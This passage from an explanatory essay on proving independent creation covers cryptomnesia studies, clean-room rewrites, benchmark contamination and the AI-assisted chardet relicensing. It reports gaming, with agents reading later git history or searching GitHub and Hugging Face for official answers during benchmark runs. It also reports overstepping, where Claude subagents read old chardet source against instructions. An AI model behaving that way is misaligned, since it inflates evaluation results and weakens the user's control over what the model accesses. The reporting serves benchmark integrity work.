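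The court inferred the copying from access and similarity, since it could not observe Harrison's subconscious. Attributing the copying to his subconscious explained how he could have copied the song and still testified honestly. Coincidence is hard to rule out completely, but the shared grace note makes it less likely. A control like the one in NEC v. Intel would have required a composer with Harrison's musical background who had never heard the song.

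A complete recording of the sessions in Copenhagen and London might have settled who first sang the grace note. It would have revealed the source only if someone had played or mentioned "He's So Fine", and the men were not aware of using that song.

### Experiments on cryptomnesia

Cryptomnesia means mistaking a memory for a new idea. Alan Brown, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, and his student Dana Murphy published the first experiments on it in 1989. Participants took turns naming members of a category, such as kinds of fruit, without repeating earlier answers. Each later tried to recall only their own answers, and then to give answers that nobody had mentioned. The experimenters counted it as plagiarism when a participant recalled someone else's answer as their own or offered it as new.

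According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants inadvertently claimed other people's ideas in 3 to 9 percent of cases. The experimenters knew who had said what, but a repeated answer could still be a coincidence. Someone who says "apple" may be remembering another participant's answer or may just have thought of a common fruit. However, Brown and Murphy found more plagiarism in both tasks than chance would produce.

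Later studies found that the rate of unconscious copying depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a computer partner to find words in four puzzles, then tried to recall their own words and find new ones. They plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, and the rates varied with the delay before the test and how thoroughly they had processed the words. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three further experiments, in which perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people retrieved their ideas affected how often they mistook other people's responses for their own.

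*Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises research published in 2007 by Stark and colleagues, which found that imagining another person's idea did not increase later plagiarism, but improving it made people substantially more likely to recall the idea as their own. People made this mistake even when the test explicitly asked them where each idea came from.

This suggests that a programmer who has spent years improving an old program may be a poor judge of which ideas in it were hers. But the increase was in the recall task, so it does not show that she would copy more when writing something new, which is closer to what a clean-room team does.

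Some later experiments also asked participants to recall their partner's answers. Participants often included their own answers by mistake, and these errors made up a larger share of what they recalled than unconscious plagiarism did. People seem to mistake their own answers for others' as well as others' for their own, so the errors needn't come from a wish to take credit.

A court cannot use any of these rates to estimate how likely a songwriter is to reuse a melody from seven years earlier, or a programmer to reuse the structure of a program, because remembering a short list of words is very different. The studies do show that people can repeat someone else's idea while trying to produce a new one, and that asking them where the idea came from does not reliably reveal the mistake.

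### The past of a clean room's members

Controlling what people read during a project doesn't remove knowledge they already have. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies used a clean room to write a compatible version of IBM's BIOS, the software that starts a personal computer. According to GoDaddy's *The dos and don'ts of reverse engineering*, the programmers on its second team had no prior knowledge of IBM's code. Altai needed to exclude Arney as well as lock up his copy of ADAPTER, because he had worked on that program and could have rewritten parts of it from memory.

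A company can ask its programmers to sign a statement that they have never seen the old code. This may deter lying, but someone who read the code years ago and has forgotten it can sign a false statement in good faith.

Employment records avoid this problem when few people have had access to the source. ADAPTER's code was confidential, so a programmer who had never worked for CA was unlikely to have seen it. The records are still imperfect evidence, because CA had let Arney take a printed copy home, where other people could in principle have read it. Work history is almost useless for showing whether a songwriter has heard a hit song. Few songwriters working in England in 1970 could have shown that they had never heard "He's So Fine".

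Screening also makes it harder to find qualified people. The engineer in NEC v. Intel had to be skilled enough to write microcode for a particular processor but could not have seen either company's version. Experience in a field makes someone better at the job, but also more likely to have come across the source. A company can relax the screening by accepting people who know what the old program does, as long as they haven't seen its code. Williams met that standard before the lawsuit, but his later conversations with Arney gave CA grounds to argue that he no longer did.

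A clean room also needs a known source to exclude. Altai knew to keep its programmers away from ADAPTER and from the version of OSCAR that contained parts of it. When Harrison started playing in Copenhagen, he had no particular song to avoid. A clean room for him would have required musicians who had never heard any song he might accidentally reproduce.

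## Coding and search benchmarks where agents looked up the answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. The people who set the problems know which answers a model must not copy. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are LLMs that can run commands or search the web over many steps. The software that runs an agent can record each step, so researchers can look for runs in which the agent opened the answer. Sometimes they can also repeat those runs with the answer out of reach and measure how much access to it had helped.

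### How to read a tool-call log

An LLM only produces text, so it can't open a file by itself. It writes a request, and a program called a harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's prompt. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) represents a run as a question followed by a series of steps. Each step consists of the model's reasoning, the action it requests and the result, called an observation. The last step has an answer and no observation.

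For each action, a harness can record the command, its arguments (details such as a file name or search terms), the returned text and the time. Many harnesses also record an exit status, a number that is 0 if the command succeeded. Here is an invented extract from the log of an agent repairing a calendar program:

| Time | Command and arguments, in plain words | Returned text | Exit status |
|---|---|---|---|
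| 10:02:11 | Search the project for "leap year" | Three file names | 0 |
| 10:02:40 | Open the file of date functions | The file's 212 lines | 0 |
| 10:03:05 | List later changes to that file | One entry, "Fix leap-year bug" | 0 |
| 10:03:19 | Display that change | The corrected code | 0 |
| 10:04:02 | Edit the file of date functions | Nothing | 0 |

The agent read the official correction 43 seconds before it edited the file.

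An examiner has to read the results in a log as well as the commands. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, a post by Poolside, which develops coding models, includes a log entry in which an agent tried to download the history of Django, a web framework, and search it for changes related to its task. The command ended with exit code 128, which signals an error. An examiner who searched the log only for suspicious commands would have counted this look-up even though it apparently failed.

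The harness writes the entries for actions and observations, so an agent can't leave one out unless it can tamper with the harness. This meets the condition in Christiano's oracle example that someone other than A should produce the list of queries. The logged reasoning is less reliable evidence because the model writes it and may leave out what influenced the answer.

### Later fixes in the SWE-bench repositories

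SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or request) that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. Its change must pass tests that it never sees. Some check the fix, and others check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and published the 500 they approved as SWE-bench Verified.

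A software repository holds a project's current files and a history of every saved change. To set up a problem, the benchmark's software restored the files to their state before the fix. In 2025, some working copies were found to still contain the later history, including the fix. An agent that asked for the full history could read the official solution and apply it. In one run, on the testing tool pytest, the model wrote that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same fix.

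The tests could not show that the agent had copied the fix, because a copied fix passes them at least as easily as an independent one. Comparing the agent's code with the official fix would not have shown it either. For one Django problem, the official fix adds two lines that stop a login attempt early if the username or password is missing, and a competent programmer could easily write the same two lines. The log is much better evidence because it contains both the request for the later history and the text that came back.

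The benchmark's maintainers said the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. This estimate may be right, but the comment they cited for it described only a quick preliminary search of the logs, and its author had no way to check existing logs automatically. The maintainers had also read many logs before the discovery without noticing the problem. They said this was because it appeared only with recent models.

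They had already tried to hide the later history and believed they had succeeded. After the discovery, they released new working environments without the relevant changes. But agents can also look for the project online, as they did in Poolside's tests after the company cleaned up the local copies. Superconductor, a software company, found 12 runs in which agents searched GitHub for the official fix. Ten runs used Grok 4.5 and two used Composer 2.5.

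Superconductor now removes everything later than the starting point from the repository and blocks direct web access. It keeps the earlier history because programmers often consult it to find out why a line of code exists. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, removes the whole history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. Cursor's method is less likely to leave some of the later history behind, but it makes the task less like ordinary programming.

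Cursor also blocks network access by default, except to an approved list of sites for downloading software packages, and calls this a best-effort control. A package site may hold later releases of the project the agent is repairing, so an overseer who allows these downloads still needs to log them.

### Benchmark answers on the web

Removing a repository's history doesn't stop agents that search the web from finding test questions together with their answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. In May and June 2025, they tested three agents from the AI search company Perplexity on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

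The researchers logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a run as contaminated if a web address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Other users had uploaded copies of the benchmarks, with answers, to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved such copies for 3.36–3.44% of HLE questions and 0.99–1.20% of SimpleQA questions. On GPQA, where each agent attempted every question four times, the rate was 1.90–4.15% of attempts. In one HLE run, the agent compared its answer with the one in the dataset and submitted the latter.

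On HLE, the agent Sonar Pro was over 10 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. The questions for which the agents found copies could have been easier, so this gap alone does not show that the copies helped. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, the agents had been no more accurate on contaminated questions in the first comparison, but blocking the site showed that Sonar Deep Research had benefited there too.

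If the 15% is in percentage points, the copies helped Sonar Pro answer about 13 more of HLE's 2,500 questions correctly, which added half a point to its total score. That would matter only in a close ranking. The method also missed copies on other sites and copies on Hugging Face whose addresses didn't include the benchmark's name.

In another experiment, the researchers limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. The questions should not require later knowledge, but scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Later copies and discussions of the questions had probably been helping the agents. The date filter relied on information that some pages lacked, so these results are only a rough indication.

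Existing precautions had failed to keep the answers off the open web. The owners of HLE and GPQA required users to request access and put canary strings in the datasets, marker texts that let developers find a benchmark and exclude it from training data. But people with access had uploaded public copies, some with the canary string removed. Those copies could end up in the training data of later models as well as in search results.

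### How much a retrieved answer helps

Wang and colleagues examined the contents of the retrieved pages, since web addresses alone don't show what a page contains. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent with complete logs available, on six sets of medical questions. They first flagged search results from sites likely to host benchmark material. For the pages the agent then visited, they measured the longest stretch of text shared with the question and had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judge whether the page also contained the answer. On the Medbullets set, DeepSeek V4 Pro detected 83.3% of the cases that human annotators had identified, with no false positives.

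The table below gives the number of questions for which the agent retrieved the answer. The last two columns give its accuracy at the step where it retrieved it and at the next step, counting each retrieval separately.

| Benchmark | Questions with the answer retrieved | Accuracy at retrieval | Accuracy one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 19.25% | 79.45% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 17.86% | 82.14% |
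| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 7.69% | 89.74% |
| HLE, medical subset | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 8% | 48% |

The jumps in accuracy exaggerate the benefit of finding the answer, because an agent that had not yet proposed an answer counted as wrong. With web search switched off, the same agent got 72.47% of the MedMCQA questions right, so it would probably have answered many of the 507 questions correctly without finding the answer.

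Wang and colleagues estimate from the HLE subset that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. The agent scored 24.83% on all 149 questions and 20.78% on the 77 for which its search results included no suspicious site, a difference of about 4 points. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions were equally difficult. But the agent retrieved the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which would account for only about 2 points. Unless the method missed other leaked answers, much of the difference must have another cause, such as the other 72 questions being easier or the suspicious sites containing useful background.

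Google's Gemini Deep Research is an even clearer example of an agent finding answers it didn't need. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it would almost certainly have answered most of the 60 correctly anyway. The log establishes access, as US copyright courts use the word, but doesn't show how much that access contributed.

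For commercial agents like Gemini, the researchers had only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited addresses, so they had to check the pages themselves. Another commercial agent, Valyu, retrieved no MedQA answers, perhaps because it appears to use restricted sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which was built from PubMed articles, so restricting an agent's sources does not prevent leakage when the questions came from those sources.

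Gemini scored 97% without search, possibly because it knows a great deal of medicine or because it saw the questions in training. An access log looks the same in both cases.

### Withholding what the model needs

One way to test for memory is to withhold information the model would need to work out an answer and see whether it answers anyway. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic an issue's text and the project's name, but not the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The models named a correct file for up to 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

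This is weaker evidence than it seems, because file names are often guessable. Someone who knows Django might guess that a bug in its username validator is in a file called "validators.py". Liang and colleagues therefore gave the models the same task with other sets of issues. They also reported results separately for issues that mentioned no file path or import statement. OpenAI's o3 had these results on them:

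| Source of the issues | Issues | o3 named a correct file |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 365 | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench problems | 158 | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 160 | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 182 | 47% |

The comparison with newer issues is the most informative, because o3 could use its knowledge of the same projects in both cases. With samples of this size, chance is very unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but it could easily explain the 7-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and the other SWE-bench problems. Liang and colleagues take the 7-point gap as a sign that models know the Verified set particularly well, though some of the other models did no better on that set than on the rest.

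o3 may have remembered roughly 40% of the Verified issues. This estimate assumes that it always names a correct file for an issue it remembers and otherwise succeeds half the time, as it did with the newer issues, which would produce its 70% success rate (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). The true figure would be lower if the newer issues were harder, for instance because they concerned files added after o3's training. A model that remembers which file changed may still have to work out the fix.

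*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with so little context that the task should have been logically impossible. The models were six times better at finding the edited files in SWE-bench Verified than in the comparison benchmarks. This gap is stronger evidence of memory the more closely the benchmarks match in difficulty and in how easy their file names are to guess.

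Liang and colleagues also tested whether models remembered the code itself. They deleted the functions that the official fix had changed and asked the models to recreate them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the official code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other popular projects. Any two correct solutions will overlap somewhat, but that alone would not explain why the share was almost twice as high for the older issues.

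In another test, the models saw only the lines before each changed section and had to continue them. They reproduced at least one changed section exactly for 11.7% to 31.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model. These percentages can't be read as rates of memorization, because some changed sections may be short and predictable, and Liang and colleagues report no comparison set for this test.

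### Details that a model could not have worked out

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorization through faults in the tests. It had engineers review 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the issue never mentions that name, so a model could fix the program correctly and still fail. A model that passes such a test has either guessed an arbitrary detail or learned it somewhere.

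GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The transcript recorded this use of memory because the model happened to write it down.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview more systematically. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the full problem and the official fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model labelled how much new information specific to the problem appeared.

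A questioner that knows the answer may give it away. Cooper raised a similar objection to the book-extraction study whose prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. OpenAI had another judge check the strongest cases for such leaks, and published examples of the exchanges. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini reproduced the official change to a pattern for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment verbatim, along with the lines below it. The comment is more telling because it has no effect on what the program does and could be phrased in many ways.

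All three models could reproduce parts of the official fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. OpenAI concluded that the models had been trained on this material. Its post does not include the number of problems affected for each model, so it does not show how much of any model's score came from memorization.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more controlled way of giving hints. Human experts divide the description of each problem into pieces, ordered from general to specific. The model first receives the problem's identifier and a few of these pieces, with no access to the code. After each round, the experts check its answer for details the model has not been shown, then either reveal more pieces or ask for more concrete evidence of recall. Because the experts know what the model has been shown, they can tell a repeated hint from new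 information. They still have to judge whether the model could have guessed a new detail.

Withheld-information tests can show that a model is able to recall an answer, but not that it relied on memory in a scored run, where it also had the code and could have worked out the fix. Han and colleagues could measure reliance on web answers by blocking a site and repeating the run, but there is no similarly simple way to block a single remembered fix. A model that fails to recall an answer may still have it in its weights, as the book experiments showed.

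OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it had questioned models about Pro's problems, it found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. OpenAI later reported that the pass rate of leading models on Pro's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Like Verified's problems, these come from the histories of existing projects, so better programming, look-ups and memorization could all have contributed to the rise. Cursor has rerun Pro with the history removed and the network restricted, which limits look-ups but doesn't remove anything the models learned about the problems in training.

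## The chardet rewrite and its published access log

Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a widely used Python package. He had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite it, then released the result under a licence that the old version did not permit. In 2026 he answered a charge of copying by publishing the AI agent's access log, which lists the old files Claude opened during the rewrite. He also tested how much of the old program Claude could describe from memory.

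Chardet guesses the character encoding of a text, the scheme that matches bytes to letters. The byte 233, for example, stands for "é" in a common Western European encoding and for "й" in a Russian one, so a program that guesses wrong displays gibberish.

### The new licence and the objection to it

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 as a Python version of C++ code from Mozilla. It carried the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a copyleft licence that lets anyone change the code but requires them to release changed versions on the same terms. Blanchard took over in 2012. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* credits him with nearly 700 commits (saved changes), compared with 48 for the next most active contributor.

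In his post *Everything Claude Saw*, Blanchard writes that the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library in 2015. The old design had also reached its limits. Between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, accuracy on his test files rose from 65% to 88%, but speed fell from 55 files a second to 11.

Version 7.0.0 came out on 2 March 2026 with the same package name and public functions. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) described it as a "ground-up" rewrite under the MIT licence, which lets people reuse code in almost any product if they keep the copyright notice.

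Two days later, a GitHub user who identified himself as Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. Willison (2026) quotes both sides in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. The user argued that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code, so this was not a clean room implementation, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard agreed that nobody had separated the people who knew the old code from the people writing the new code. But he called a clean room a means to an end, and said he could show by measurement that the new code was independent.

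Blanchard also wrote that he had begun in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". This was incomplete at best, because Willison noticed that the published plan for the rewrite referred to charsets.py, a file from the old version. Blanchard's post mentions a further licence change on 24 March, so he apparently published the full log at least three weeks after the release, when he already had a position to defend.

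### An approximate clean room

Blanchard calls his process an approximation of a clean room. He wrote the specification and Claude wrote the code, but both had some knowledge of the old program. He chose Claude mainly for speed. The rewrite took five days, and he would have needed months to do it in his spare time. He had also worked with the old version for more than a decade, so he expected people to distrust any code he wrote himself, while Claude's choices would at least not come from his habits.

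Using Claude to write the new code replaced one implementer who knew the old code with another. Meeker suggests in *The Chardet Controversy* that an AI can serve as a neutral actor between the person who writes the specification and the person who develops the new program. Claude fits that description badly because it could describe much of the old program before the work began.

The specification began as a list of 13 requirements, which Blanchard published. They include high accuracy, speed and the same public functions. Only one clearly reflects the old program's internals. It tells Claude to avoid writing very large tables of values into the code, which one version of Python loads slowly. Blanchard later directed the design and reviewed the code, so he gave Claude more than this list. But the transcripts include his messages, whereas in the Altai case the court had only conflicting evidence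 about what Williams had learned from Arney.

Blanchard told Claude not to use LGPL code or look at the existing chardet. He acknowledges that such instructions reduce but do not eliminate the chance of reproducing training data. He also set Claude Code, the program through which Claude edits files and runs commands, to ask permission for everything except git commands. Git manages a project's saved history and can also download one, so the commands he had approved in advance could have fetched the old code.

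### What Claude opened

The log covers both Claude and its subagents, which are other instances of the model that work independently on parts of a task. It lists one session in which Claude tried and failed to reach the old code, and five in which it read some of it.

| Date and session | Old files read | How it came about | What Claude took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February, 9716a5c6 | None | A subagent tried twice to list the old repository's files, and Blanchard refused | Nothing |
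| 25 February, 8d07e8d1 and 61b56883 | charsets.py | Blanchard told Claude to fetch it | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February, 5b390cbc | create_language_model.py, languages.py | Blanchard told Claude to look at them | Matches between encodings and languages, character substitutions, rules for splitting Vietnamese letters |
| 26 February, 2c440c84 | \_\_init\_\_.py, from versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Blanchard asked for a speed and accuracy comparison with the old versions | Names and default values of the public functions' parameters |
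| 27 February, c9716c23 | universaldetector.py and \_\_init\_\_.py, from version 6.0.0 | Subagents read them without a request from Blanchard | A confidence threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names, compatibility rules, public function definitions |

After the refusals on the first day, Blanchard moved the new project to a folder away from his copy of the old one, and Claude stopped looking for that copy. But the old code was still publicly available on GitHub, and two days later the subagents read it through a tool that fetches files from that site. Blanchard admits that he should have set up stricter controls.

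Several of the other reads were deliberate. He had Claude read charsets.py, which he had written, because he wanted the new version to classify encodings as 6.0.0 did. He told Claude to take inspiration from create_language_model.py, whose 31 commits were all his. For languages.py, where 14 of the 17 commits were his, he asked Claude to use the data but not copy the code. So the old program contributed material to the new one at his request, though he says he owns the copyright in that material.

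Blanchard's summary does not quite match his log. He wrote that subagents read old source code in three sessions "despite my instructions". The log has five sessions in which subagents read old code, and in three of them Blanchard had told Claude to read the files.

The most serious reading was on 27 February, when all 567 lines of universaldetector.py were in Claude's prompt while it generated code. That file coordinates the old program's detection, and Blanchard concedes that it contains patterns from Mozilla's original design. These include the rules for choosing which detectors to run and for comparing their confidence. Claude was working on compatibility with the old public functions at the time, and Blanchard had committed the detection engine two days earlier. If the commit dates are right, the file could not have influenced the engine's first version, though it could have influenced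 anything written later. The dates do not rule out influence from the files Claude read on 25 February, the day Blanchard committed the engine.

Blanchard adds that 510 of the 567 lines are his, according to git blame, a command that credits each line to the last person who changed it. This is weak evidence of who designed the file, because a programmer who renames a variable in someone else's line gets credit for the whole line. Across the whole program, the number of lines credited to Pilgrim fell from 2,999 in an earlier fork to 1,282 in version 3.0.0. That release changed many names to modern conventions, so renaming probably explains some of the drop.

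According to the log, Claude never opened the old detectors for individual encodings, the state machines that checked sequences of bytes, or the tables of character frequencies. It did search the old language-model files for one label, and such a search normally returns the matching lines, so those files did not stay entirely out of its prompt. Blanchard's conclusion that none of the core detection code entered the prompt is true only if the file that coordinated detection does not count as core.

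Readers have to trust Blanchard that the published log is complete. He chose which transcripts to publish, and he had a reputation and a licence to protect, though he says he left nothing out. A signature from the time of the run would make later changes easier to detect. But the log includes facts that hurt his case, especially that universaldetector.py was read, which a dishonest editor would have been tempted to remove.

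### What Claude remembered

Tux Machines' early report, *Chardet dispute shows how AI will kill software licensing* (2026), called it unclear whether Claude had learned chardet's code in training, and Willison thought this very likely but impossible to confirm. Blanchard tested it by asking Claude to describe chardet's old architecture in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running any commands.

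Blanchard published the answer in *chardet architecture regurgitation*. It explains how chardet worked through a text one byte at a time, with a separate state machine for each encoding. In one example, the input begins with the two bytes that represent the Chinese character 你 in GB2312. In UTF-8, the first of these bytes marks the start of a two-byte character, so the second must fall within a particular range. It doesn't, so chardet rules out UTF-8. Both bytes are valid in GB2312 and, so far, in a Japanese encoding. To choose between these two encodings, chardet checks how common the resulting characters are in Chinese and in Japanese.

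Blanchard compared the description with version 5.2.0, the latest that Claude Opus 4.6 could have seen in training. Claude had got the hierarchy of detectors wrong, left out three of them and given the wrong formula for confidence in UTF-8. The old code names three states of its state machines and uses plain numbers for the steps in between, but Claude had made up the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for these steps.

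He concludes that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but had no reliable copy of the code. The test supports the first claim better than the second. He had asked for a description, and a model that makes mistakes in a description may still continue a file word for word when given its opening lines, which is how the extraction tests on books worked. The answer also does not prove that Claude had trained on chardet's own files, since Mozilla's code has the same design and Mozilla published a research paper about it. This hardly matters for the dispute, because Claude knew the design whichever source it came from.

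In one case, the dates help distinguish what Claude remembered from what it looked up. Blanchard wrote charsets.py for version 6.0.0, which came out on 22 February, three days before the rewrite began. Claude is unlikely to have learned that file's classification of encodings by era in training, and the log shows where it got the classification.

### What the code comparisons found

Blanchard used two plagiarism detectors to compare successive versions of chardet. JPlag reduces each program to a sequence of tokens, ignoring names and formatting, and looks for runs of tokens that the programs share. Copydetect uses winnowing, the fingerprinting method behind MOSS, and reports on individual files.

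| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that JPlag's average similarity can be misleading when one program is much longer than the other. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code and was plainly a continuation of 5.2.0, yet their average similarity was only 3.30%. If two programs have A and B tokens and M of them match, JPlag's average is 2M/(A + B), while its maximum is M divided by the length of the shorter program. Suppose a new version of a 1,000-token program keeps 800 of the tokens and adds 49,200 others. The maximum is 80%, but the average is 1,600/51,000, or 3.1%. The average for 6.0.0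 was low for a similar reason, because that version contains more than 280,000 lines of automatically generated code.

For the same reason, the 0.04% average between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, which ShiftMag also quotes, is not very informative. The maximum of 1.30% is more informative because it is measured against the shorter program, the rewrite. JPlag found three matches totaling 47 tokens, which implies that the rewrite has about 3,600 tokens. One match pairs two lists of imported components, another pairs two standard command-line setups, and the third pairs a list of language codes with a series of unrelated settings.

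Copydetect's maximum of 59.21% can mislead, because it comes from a three-line file that starts the program and looks much the same in any Python package. A 10% match between universaldetector.py and its replacement, detector.py, is more interesting. Much of it is the public interface, which Blanchard had kept on purpose, but both files also count zero bytes to recognise certain encodings and have a table that replaces some encoding names with others, such as "ascii" with "Windows-1252".

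Blanchard argues that anyone would arrive at such a table independently, because it consists of facts about encodings. He is partly right, since chardet's *Changelog* notes that the standard for web browsers also treats ASCII text as Windows-1252. But his log lists the old table's entries among what the subagents extracted on 27 February, so the overlap probably came from the old file. A few lines of compatibility data may not matter legally, but the log explains the match better than the comparison alone does.

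Blanchard's third check was git blame, which attributes none of the 3,931 lines in version 7.0.0 to Pilgrim, even with its most aggressive search for copied code. That search can find passages moved from another file, but not thoroughly reworded ones. Git blame attributes every line to Blanchard, who says he did not write the code by hand, so it is a poor guide to who wrote the code. All three checks depend on the code's wording or sequence and would miss a well-disguised copy, although Blanchard calls them independent.

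*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) gives an example of that weakness. If an LLM had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a similarity checker would have found little in common, but most people would still call the translation a derived work. The functional-memorization experiments had the same problem.

Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is more informative on this question than any of his scores. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each updating its own confidence, and picked the one with the highest. The new one passes the text through 12 stages, each of which either returns an answer or eliminates candidates. To check multi-byte encodings, the old program stepped through its own tables, while the new one tries to decode the text with Python and checks whether that fails. For many other encodings, the old program sorted pairs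 of characters into four levels of likelihood, while the new one compares the frequencies of byte pairs with a stored profile for each language and encoding.

A translation into Lisp would have kept the old structure. The new version's speed also suggests a real change. Chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports that it runs 28 times faster than 6.0.0 in ordinary Python, which restyling the code alone would be unlikely to achieve.

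Blanchard also found that three other encoding detectors, from Mozilla, Google and IBM, share the rewrite's basic approach of eliminating candidates and scoring the rest by frequency. He takes this as evidence that the problem leads programmers to similar solutions. These detectors are a looser control than the engineer in NEC v. Intel, because IBM's drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet. Claude may also have learned all three in training, so the rewrite could resemble them because Claude remembered them. The plagiarism scores cannot rule this out because they compare chardet only with its own earlier versions. This possibility does not affect the LGPL dispute, but it would matter to a claim that the design was original.

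### Whether memory makes the rewrite a copy

Blanchard considers a source in the prompt riskier than the same source in the training data. A file in the prompt is available word for word, whereas training mixes it with millions of others. Claude's mistakes in the recall test suggest that it could not reliably reconstruct the code. Blanchard is probably right about verbatim copying in this case, although popular code often exists in many copies, which makes memorization more likely.

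But JPlag and Copydetect can find verbatim copying without any log. They are much worse at finding a borrowed design, and Claude could describe the old design without opening a file. If the new version had kept the old system of parallel detectors, the log would still have shown that Claude never opened the old detectors' files, and critics could reasonably have said that Claude didn't need to. The different architecture is therefore better evidence against copying from memory than the short list of opened files.

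A stricter objection is that a model trained on a program can never cleanly implement its replacement. Blanchard accepts that this really differs from earlier clean rooms, whose programmers had not memorized the source. The objection describes the process correctly, but as a rule it would also bar Blanchard from writing a replacement. Willison recalls a comment that it would be absurd if volunteering for an open-source library barred someone from ever writing a replacement. Meeker points out that nobody can completely insulate a developer from public code. A company can still look for a programmer who has never read chardet, but users of a model trained on most public code have no such choice.

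Blanchard's main reply is that only the output matters. He quotes the programmer known as antirez, who called the clean-room method "just an optimization in case of litigation". In a comment that Willison quotes, Richard Fontana, an author of the current LGPL, similarly saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to carry the LGPL, because as far as he knew nobody had identified any surviving protected material. Meeker thinks this analysis of the copyright question is probably right.

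The Altai judgment largely supports them. The history of Altai's rewrite mattered more to the trade-secret claim, which has no obvious counterpart when the source code is public. But Altai did not choose the expert who compared the programs, whereas Blanchard chose his own tools and decided for himself which similarities were innocent. His critics can repeat the comparison because both versions are public. According to a copy of chardet's project description, he restored Pilgrim's lost commits to make comparison easier.

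*Everything Claude Saw* also relies on Sony v. Connectix and Google v. Oracle, in which courts accepted copying as fair use. Those cases may help show that a rewrite is lawful, but not that it is original. Blanchard notes that neither involved AI, and when he wrote, no court had ruled on a rewrite of this kind.

In OSnews' *The great license-washing has begun*, Thom Holwerda compares the rewrite to a pupil replacing words in a classmate's homework with synonyms, which he argues is still plagiarism. The comparison would fit a restyled copy, but the evidence about chardet's architecture suggests that the rewrite isn't one. Ronacher, a programmer who welcomes the change, thinks the new version keeps only the old name.

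Some people who accept the rewrite still object to its name, though the name has no bearing on whether Claude copied the code. ShiftMag argues that Blanchard's mistake was to ship an allegedly independent program as the next version of the old one. Blanchard replies that the package has 130 million downloads a month, and that keeping the name gave users the improvements without any effort.

Other developers worry about people who would be less careful. Someone could give an old program to an LLM, ask for a description of what it does, and have a second session write new code from that description. The second session's log would contain no old source files, so an examiner would also need the description and the first session's log.

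### Licences since the dispute

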